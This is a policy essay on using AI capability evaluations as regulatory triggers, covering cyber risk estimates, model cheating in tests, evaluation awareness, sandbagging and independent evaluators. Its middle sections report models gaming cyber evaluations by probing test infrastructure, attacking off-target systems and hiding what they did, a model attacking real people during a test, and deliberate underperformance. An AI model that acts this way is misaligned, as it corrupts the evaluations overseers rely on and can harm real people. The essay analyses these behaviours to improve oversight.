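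Epoch AI could not build a comparable index for finding software flaws, because models already scored close to the maximum on the existing tests. It instead counted serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Some of this rise may reflect greater spending rather than a leap in ability, because Anthropic had just given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits to search their own software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on using them.

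Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several other AI tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and considered the model as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious, both of which save people time.

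So the evidence for covering Mythos Preview as a major advance would have been good under a law aimed at models that write exploits, but much weaker under a law aimed at models that find unknown flaws. A single average "cyber score" would hide that difference. The count of flaws depends on spending as well as ability, so real-world data are not automatically more valid than test scores. To separate the two, a tester could give an old and a new model the same budget to search the same code.

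The organisations were also looking for flaws so they could repair them. A high score on finding flaws may therefore predict safer software or more attacks, depending on who gets the model first and how quickly they use it.

### Turning a score into an estimate of risk

Researchers have tried to use expert judgement to link test scores to real-world risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with the step in an attack on a large US company where a criminal group develops malware and installs it on the company's systems. Forecasters had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at that step without AI.

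The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five hacking problems from Cybench. The fastest human teams had taken from seven minutes to five and a half hours to solve them. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. Their answers implied a 30% to 35% chance with the models of the time, and a 40% to 65% chance with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

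If every other link stayed the same, the expected damage would rise in proportion. It would be 1.2 (30 / 25) to 1.4 (35 / 25) times as high with the models of the time, and 1.6 to 2.6 times as high with a model that had mastered Cybench. Mythos Preview has since essentially saturated Cybench, so the higher range now applies to an existing model.

These figures come from a small group of experts, only seven of whom answered every question. The researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed about what the tests meant. For a task that had taken the fastest team 42 minutes, the final estimates were 35% to 45% in one group and 27% to 28% in the other. The first group thought that a model with such skills would greatly help criminals who lacked them. The second thought that isolated puzzles had little to do with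 the messy work of making malware. Testing models on more puzzles of the same kind would not settle this disagreement, but a trial comparing attackers with and without a model could.

A later paper, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine complete attack scenarios. The basic formula is:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

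In one scenario, groups of about ten skilled criminals break into medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The paper's best estimates without AI were ten such groups, each making 200 attempts a year, with a roughly 10% chance that an attack succeeds technically and an about 30% chance that the victim then pays. That gives 10 × 200 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 60 paid ransoms a year. At about $100,000 each, they would total $6 million, not counting the victims' other losses.

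The uncertainty is very large even without AI in the model. There could plausibly be anywhere from one to 40 groups, each making 75 to 500 attempts a year. The total could therefore range from 75 to 20,000 attempts a year, although the number of groups and the attempts per group are unlikely to both be extreme.

A hacking test cannot measure how many new criminals a model will attract, but the formula shows that this can matter as much as technical success. If AI raised the chance of technical success from 10% to 15%, the number of paid ransoms would rise from 60 to 90. It would rise by just as much if AI brought in five more groups without changing the success rate.

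For the ransomware scenario, nine human experts estimated how much AI would change each quantity. For the others, the researchers used a language model to simulate the experts, because collecting so many human estimates would have taken too long. When they tried both methods on the ransomware scenario, the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large. The paper assumes that attackers have full access to the AI and leaves out most of what defenders might do with it. It advises against using its exact figures to make decisions.

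Anterola and colleagues go further and estimate the effect of making a model as capable as Mythos Preview publicly available. Their illustrative figure is $67.9 billion in extra damage a year. It depends on an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Varying that estimate alone across its interval would move the result from about $14 billion to about $136 billion. Many of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions.

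The only firm conclusion drawn from the calculation is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in damage. The $1 billion figure comes from SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, but the law applies it to damage from a single incident. Most of the $67.9 billion comes from many smaller crimes such as phishing, so a yearly total above $1 billion does not show that a model could cause a catastrophe.

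The legal trigger they propose does not depend on the dollar figure. It would cover any model whose rate of completing AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones", with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, is statistically distinguishable from zero. Under the statistical method they chose, a single completion is always enough to meet that test. For biology, they found the evidence too limited to calculate a risk.

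In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found no consensus on how best to model AI risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that simplified risk scores could encourage people to settle questions too early. For now, risk models are more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for choosing between cut-offs of 60% and 65%. In the ransomware case, better data on the number of criminal groups might improve the estimate more than another hacking test.

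### Whether to wait for evidence of harm

Regulators could avoid this guesswork by regulating a model only after similar models have caused real harm. A real incident involves every step needed to cause harm, and experts' predictions can be badly wrong. Before the biology trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. Some sceptics made a similar argument about Mythos Preview, pointing out that GPT-5.5 had matched it on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release.

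That last argument is weak because the comparison relied partly on the early version of Mythos Preview, and because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with extra safeguards and a programme that limited access to some of its abilities. The lack of a catastrophe could mean either that the model was not very dangerous or that the precautions worked.

The value of waiting for real-world evidence depends on how often the harm would occur. Cyberattacks happen constantly, so a large increase should eventually appear in the figures, although many victims keep attacks secret and attackers rarely reveal their methods. Biological catastrophes are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence that the risk is low. Even if AI added a 2% chance of one each year, about 98% of years would pass without one, and the first clear evidence of the danger might be a catastrophe.

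foxphilip notes in the blog post *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report discussed AI cyber risk in largely hypothetical terms in 2025 but described real incidents in 2026, including some in which state-level attackers used AI to carry out parts of their attacks. These incidents are evidence that the danger is real, but they don't show which test score should trigger a rule. That would require knowing which models the attackers used and what they could have done without them.

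*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), urges policymakers to act on the capability evidence without delay. This is supported by how quickly open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones on cyber tests, which takes only months. A government that waited for a full year of crime figures would probably find that anyone could already download a model with the ability it wanted to restrict.

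Controlled trials provide evidence sooner than real incidents do, but they are still slow. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. A regulator could impose light duties based on a test score and run regular trials to decide whether to tighten or drop those duties.

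## When the model itself distorts the result

A model that has to find a hidden flag in a simulated network may look for the answer in the testing software instead. If that works, the model gets credit for an attack it never carried out, and its score is too high. If a model instead recognised the test and deliberately did badly, its score would be too low, and a law might exempt a dangerous model. Testers have documented many cases of the first problem. The second is still mostly hypothetical, but concern has grown because models now recognise tests so often.

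### Shortcuts that raise a score

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the scope of the task or against the rules. The label does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

According to CyberScoop, the study covered three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and two from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. All five tried to cheat in some attempts without being prompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate at 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* puts it at 7.8% for Mythos Preview. Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked a computer that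 was not the target, or probed the testing software to see if it would leak the answer.

To find these cases, AISI had another language model read the transcript of each attempt and flag anything that looked like cheating. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on examples found by hand to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor does miss some cases, the published rates are minimums. Asking the tested models was not reliable, because they did not always admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

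AISI did not publish scores both with and without the cheating. It reviews transcripts by hand before releasing any capability result, and to its knowledge none of its published scores counts a success achieved by cheating. Without that review, cheating could push a score over a legal threshold, as a rough calculation shows. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% on the expert-level hacking tasks. If it had cheated in 14.1% of those attempts, and every cheat had turned a failure into a success, its score would have been 66.5%, just over the invented law's 65% line. The real effect would probably be smaller, since many attempts to cheat fail.

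A tester who finds cheating also has to decide how to correct the score. Suppose a model makes 105 attempts, of which 55 succeed honestly, 15 succeed by cheating and 35 fail. The uncorrected score is 66.7%. It falls to 52.4% if the tester counts the cheats as failures, or to 61.1% (55 out of 90) if the tester excludes them. With the same margin of error as GPT-5.4's score, the probability that the model's true ability is above 65% would be about 0.10 for the 52.4% score and 0.35 for the 61.1% score.

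When a model cheats on some attempts, it is better to close the loophole and run those attempts again than to count them as failures or leave them out. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck.

A regulator can't correct for cheating by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models become more capable, and thinks the rate depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. At worst, cheating can make a whole evaluation unusable. AISI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating significantly affected.

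### When a shortcut is evidence of danger

A mistake in the set-up made one of AISI's hacking tasks impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and it wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI said the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

That task should score zero because the model did not find the flag. But breaking in would have shown that the model could hack a real, defended system, which is stronger evidence of danger than solving a puzzle. Testers should therefore exclude the shortcut from the score and record it as a separate finding.

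How much the finding matters depends on whether an attacker could use the same shortcut elsewhere. Copying a published solution to a competition problem shows only that the model can search the internet. But a published exploit for a real software flaw would work against any company that had not yet repaired the flaw. If the law is meant to address the threat from unskilled criminals, who can also use the internet, the test should probably let the model look up such exploits and count that as a success.

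A shortcut can also be evidence of how a model behaves, as distinct from what it is able to do. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from badly aligned models, from "very low" to "low". It said in its August 2026 Risk Report that it had become less certain after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cyber evaluations.

One possible excuse for harmful behaviour in a test is that the model thought everything was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this after an incident in July 2026 in which the model tried to attack real people during an AISI test. In simulated repeats, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real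 people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. The model may state this openly, or researchers may infer it from the model's internal activity. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). A Chinese news report on the same work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

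Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is much lower, at 43%, mainly because it measures something else. It is the share of transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour in which readings of its internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. An investigator took the readings, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more indicating such a link. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the figure from the model's system card.

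| What the testers counted | Model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | Mythos 5.2 | 96% |
| Internal readings linked awareness to a choice | Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| The same | Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| The same | Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| The same | Opus 5 | 32% |
| Suspected a test without writing it down | Mythos Preview | 29% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card, as reported in Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Only the four figures from the same audit are comparable, and they show a modest rise. The table does not establish a rise from 29% to 96% within a year. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) points out that claims about evaluation awareness need stated conditions, denominators and scoring methods.

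OpenAI has found evaluation awareness in its models too. Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), describes more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports the company's view that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

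### Why awareness matters more for conduct than for ability

A model that recognises a test can easily behave better than usual, so the test may give a poor idea of how it normally behaves. But recognising the test doesn't let the model show a hacking ability that it doesn't have, just as spotting the examiner in a driving test doesn't help anyone park.

AISI calls establishing whether a model would misbehave if it had the chance a significantly harder scientific problem than testing what it can do. Good results are especially hard to interpret when the model may know it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better. The newer models may have been better trained or more aware of the test.

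A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With this statement, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task and one wording.

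If the result holds up, awareness and cheating would partly offset each other in a capability test. A model that knew it was being tested would take fewer shortcuts, so more of its successes would be genuine. But a test of how often the model cheats would be less accurate, because the model would look more honest than it is in ordinary use.

### What it would take to lower a capability score

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that benchmarks may systematically underestimate the risk from the most capable models, because models can detect tests and adjust their behaviour. For that conclusion to hold for tests of ability, at least three things besides awareness of being tested would have to be true.

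The model would need some tendency to score low, which might come from instructions, from training, or from a goal that a low score would serve. Without one, a model that recognises a hacking test may try harder, because developers generally train models to succeed at tasks. A model might also decline a task because it suspects that the testers are checking whether it will refuse. That would be an ordinary refusal, which reviewers can catch by reading the transcript.

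The model would also have to fail convincingly. If it solved hard problems but missed easy ones of the same kind, testers would suspect that something was wrong.

Finally, the model would have to hold back consistently. Suppose a model can solve a task 70% of the time but deliberately fails nine attempts out of ten. Its average score would be 7%, but it would have about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A law that counts any success is therefore harder to evade this way than one based on an average.

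According to the law firm CMS in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found in December 2025 that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but there was not yet evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. In an exercise AISI published the same month, testers tried ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance but could not reliably tell which models were doing it.

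A regulator's level of concern should depend on how many dangerous models deliberately hold back on tests. Suppose that before a test there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and that the test catches 95% of dangerous models that do their best and never flags a harmless one. A low score then cuts the chance of danger to about 2%. If one dangerous model in five holds back successfully, the chance after a low score is about 9%. A regulator who acts on any probability above 10% would still exempt the model. That decision would change only if more than about 22% of dangerous models held back. Nobody has a good estimate of the real share, but the example shows that a model's awareness of being tested is not enough reason to disregard every low score.

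### What a regulator could require

Requiring testers to review transcripts is the most useful measure against cheating, and such review is already practical on a large scale. NIST says the American institute built a tool to search its past evaluation transcripts for cheating. Anthropic used Claude in a separate search, reviewing 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged for signs that models had reached the internet during tests. A law could require the tester to keep complete transcripts and report how many attempts the review flagged, how many it probably missed and how the tester corrected the score. People should check a sample by hand, especially if a company uses its own model as the reviewer.

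Realistic tasks would make tests harder to recognise. Inconsistent data or odd responses from a tool can reveal that a task is a test. AISI reported in April 2026 that, in one of its experiments, an AI agent in a supposedly isolated test environment identified the institute by name, inferred who its human operator was and pieced together some of the institute's recent research. But realism has limits. AISI also found that month that every model it tested could, when prompted, reliably tell the institute's scenarios apart from records of real use. Realism can also be dangerous. AISI had allowed internet access in the tests that led to the July 2026 incident, to match what a human attacker could do.

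A regulator could also require developers to compare test results with what happens after release. If users get a model to do things it failed to do in the test, the score was too low. The comparison is even more useful for assessing how a model behaves than for assessing what it can do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the model's most worrying behaviour appeared only when Anthropic's staff were using it under monitoring, after an initial 24-hour review. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that the EU already requires reports of serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models, while the US has no standard mandatory channel for reporting AI failures. The comparison works least well for open-weight models, because developers can't see how people use their copies.

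Data from normal use could also show how artificial a test is. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports that Claude models showed signs of suspecting a test, without saying so, in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding benchmarks, but in less than 1% of normal use. A regulator could ask for the rates in testing and in normal use, and treat a large gap as a reason to improve the test.

Companies already disclose some signs that their models are aware of being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a subsection on awareness and deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but its cybersecurity chapter does not. Reporting how often a model shows awareness is not enough to establish how awareness affected the results. cheema's main criticism of Anthropic is that its system card gives little or no estimate of how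 awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

A developer could measure this as peralice did, by running the same task with and without a line that identifies it as a test. Detecting a drop in a hacking score from 60% to 40% would take roughly 95 independent attempts under each condition, and detecting a five-point drop would take more than 1,500. If the two scores match, that is some evidence that awareness of being tested doesn't affect the score, although the model may have recognised the test without the extra line.

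The law should require developers to report how often their models show awareness of being tested, but it should not set a maximum rate. A developer penalised for a high rate could train its model to stop mentioning tests, which would lower the reported rate even if the model recognised tests as often as before.

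## Who runs the test and who checks the tester

A developer that has to keep transcripts and report cheating may still get to decide what counts as cheating. In the invented example of Alder, the developer must pay for an outside audit if the model breaks into the simulated network in ten of its 20 attempts, but not if it succeeds in nine. Because a single attempt can determine whether the company pays, few people would want it to grade the attempts alone.

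Legislators can assign the test to the developer, a contractor the developer pays, an independent body with access rights, or a government agency.

| Who tests | Usual access | Who pays | Who can withhold results | Which way the incentives push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything, at every stage | The developer | The developer | Towards scores below the line and tests that don't delay a release |
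| A paid contractor | Whatever the contract grants | The developer | Usually the developer | Towards results that win the next contract |
| An independent body | Agreed models, reasoning text, documents and staff | Donors, or a levy on the industry | The developer in part, if it can redact | Towards staying welcome at the company, or towards findings that attract donors |
| A government body | Whatever the company offers, unless a law compels more | Taxpayers | The government, and the company where it supplied information in confidence | Towards caution after an accident, and leniency when ministers want investment |

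Testers need several kinds of access and may get some without the others. A model with its safeguards switched on may score low only because it refuses. The reasoning text the model writes before answering can reveal that it suspected a test or planned to cheat, and internal documents can show which results the company left out. Testers also need time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* described METR's hurried work on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025. METR thought more elicitation would have produced higher scores.

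### When developers test themselves

Self-testing lets a developer evaluate a model throughout training, with its best engineers and tools, and without sharing secrets outside the company. But a company that chooses its own tests can get a reassuring result without falsifying anything.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, describes a 1937 drug disaster. A laboratory at the US company S.E. Massengill cleared a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The company shipped 633 crates. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. Nobody tested it for toxicity until after the first deaths, when an American Medical Association laboratory did.

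A company can also choose how to describe a result close to a threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up that AI had brought to its research at less than twofold, which would have given a regulator who read only that version little reason to prepare. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's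 early-warning threshold.

Candour can also put a company at a disadvantage. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while one that says little avoids this exposure. Voluntary reports earn only limited trust in any case, because nobody verifies them.

A regulator can deter false reports by repeating some of the tests and fining developers who lied. If hiding a result would save Alder's developer $5 million and the regulator repeats one test in ten, the fine has to exceed $50 million to make lying unprofitable, even if every repeat exposes the lie. But it is hard to prove a lie from scores alone. Suppose the developer reports eight successes in 20 attempts and the regulator then gets 14. If the model's true success rate is 55% and the attempts are independent, about 8% of honest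 pairs of tests would differ by at least that much. The regulator would need the transcripts and settings to tell whether the developer had, for example, cut the token budget without disclosing it.

### New York's hiring law

Self-testing is even weaker if companies also decide whether the law covers them. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers using such software must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year, publish the results, and tell applicants that they use it. But each employer decides for itself whether its software influences decisions enough for the law to apply.

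For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers. They found reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). The students could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because some might not have used the kind of software it covers or might have decided that their software was exempt. The researchers use "null compliance" to describe this situation, in which a missing report does not prove a violation, so neither the public nor the city can easily act on it.

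The audits that did appear were mostly favourable. In nearly all of them, the software selected people from each group at more than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases. Employers with worse results may have concluded that the law didn't apply to them.

The same could happen if an AI law covered any model that its developer "determines to be capable of serious cyberattacks". The two-stage design avoids much of this problem, because a developer has less room to argue about training compute. Requiring developers to file a short signed statement when they consider a model exempt would also help, because a regulator could then challenge their reasons.

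### Contractors that the developer pays

Hiring an outsider adds expertise and a second opinion, but the outsider depends on the client for future work. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit, although the true levels were often higher.

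For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which one mattered most. A chimney measurement is also easier to repeat than an AI evaluation that depends on weeks of elicitation. This probably makes the conflict of interest worse for AI, because a contractor can put less effort into finding a model's abilities without reporting an obviously wrong number.

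### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the most developed example of an independent body with wide access, and it grew in stages. For a review in 2025, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which each participating company shared its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text. Each company approved what METR could disclose.

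Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), six people received company computers and desks and could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic gave up any veto over their risk analyses, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

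Two reviews from the following weeks show how publication rights work in practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. They relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic redacted nothing. METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research, published on November 5, drew on much more private data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to protect details "that could accelerate other AI developers".

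So wider access can leave the public able to check less of an evaluation, because the evaluator sees more confidential material that it has to leave out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an important protection: METR could reveal that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they still cannot check the withheld evidence themselves.

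Anthropic's standard for independence is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access and free tokens. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its operational independence is less clear when its team works at Anthropic's desks, on Anthropic's computers, for as long as Anthropic allows.

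### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, introduced narrower arrangements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes others.

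| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
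| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI's protocols also include disclosure periods, which can delay publication. A delay makes sense if a report describes a weakness that attackers could use before the company repairs it. A delay does more damage when a regulator needs the finding before a release, so a law should let the regulator see the full report at once, even if the public has to wait.

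The rule on staff interviews is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say over testimony that might embarrass it.

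Mowshowitz thinks the four organisations are good choices but says the terms fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. The label "independent assessor" can evidently cover quite different relationships, so a law that used it would have to define it.

These assessments focus on how models behave during training and internal use, and none is designed to check the kind of dangerous-capability score that would trigger a legal duty. OpenAI does commission outside tests of hacking and laboratory planning, as it did for GPT-5, but describes them as a supplement to the evaluations it runs under its own safety framework.

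Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for starting this early. Outside testers used to see mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release, but a model can do harm inside the company long before then. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testing the model alone cannot measure. Embedding testers helps less with capability thresholds. An embedded tester could confirm that the company submitted its strongest version and ran the tests it reported, but a final test with a generous budget might work nearly as well for the score itself.

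### Testing by a government body

A government tester doesn't depend on repeat business, and it may hold classified knowledge about weapons and attackers that a company can't obtain. But it also has its own interests. A government that wants AI investment may prefer not to hear bad news. An agency such as the US National Security Agency, which both defends computer systems and breaks into foreign ones, may want to use a hacking model it has just judged dangerous.

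A government body that cannot legally demand access is in much the same position as METR. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute in September 2026.

Governments can set a good example by publishing their testing methods. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they described their methods in detail and included the instructions for an automated grader. Outside researchers could reuse or criticize those instructions.

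Anyone can also test a model after its release. METR has evaluated several models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba without the developers' involvement. Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which legally protect outside evaluators who test a product in good faith. Such tests are a useful check on what a company reported, but they come too late to inform the decision to release the model. Testers of a closed model also usually have to work with its safeguards on.

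### What a report has to contain

The public can't repeat most pre-deployment tests, so it has to judge them from the written report. Ulurmak and Kurban treat a developer's system card as authoritative about the procedure the company says it followed, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, then proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. Its requirements fall into six groups.

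| What the report covers | Examples of what it should state | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The harm and attackers the test represents, and which result would cause concern | Whether the test fits the legal threshold |
| Test and grading | Number of tasks, a sample task, the scoring method | Whether the test is too easy or the grading unreliable |
| Elicitation | Model version, safeguards, tools and effort | Whether a low score might reflect refusals or a small budget |
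| Model's results | Scores, number of runs and uncertainty | Whether the score is clearly on one side of the line |
| Human comparison | Who took the same test and how they did | Whether a score of 50% is impressive |
| Interpretation | How the results led to the decision, and what would have changed it | Whether the decision follows from the evidence |

In the biology study, beginners using Alder did no better than beginners using a search engine. A company could report only that finding, but a report that met the standard would also include whether the study had 12 participants or 200, whether Alder refused half of their questions, and how large a difference would have worried the company. A result from only 12 people would give almost no reason to lift precautions.

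The standard improves the description of a test, but a company can accurately describe a poor test, and readers may be unable to confirm that a description is true. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, stresses evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests, as well as their access. If a test result is to trigger regulation, an assessor with access should confirm the reported conditions and repeat a sample of the attempts. The published version could leave out dangerous questions, as long as readers are told what kind of material is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it.

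### Accredited assessors

Accreditation would limit official tests to organisations that an authority has checked for competence and conflicts of interest. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a far-reaching version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Competition might produce better methods, but it might also reward the most lenient regulator, so the system would depend on the government's willingness to revoke licences.

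Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent certification for a different reason. Buyers who can't tell trustworthy AI from imitations discount every company's claims equally, so companies gain little by spending on safety. A credible certificate would let careful companies prove that their AI is trustworthy. The certificate would cover the real-world benefits and harms of a whole system, so it could not simply replace a test of what a model can do.

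An accrediting agency would need a way to check whether assessors are any good. It could borrow an idea from research on hidden abilities and send each applicant a model trained to conceal a skill the agency already knows about. Assessors who repeatedly failed to find it would not get a licence. Unlike a review of qualifications, this would directly test their skill at elicitation.

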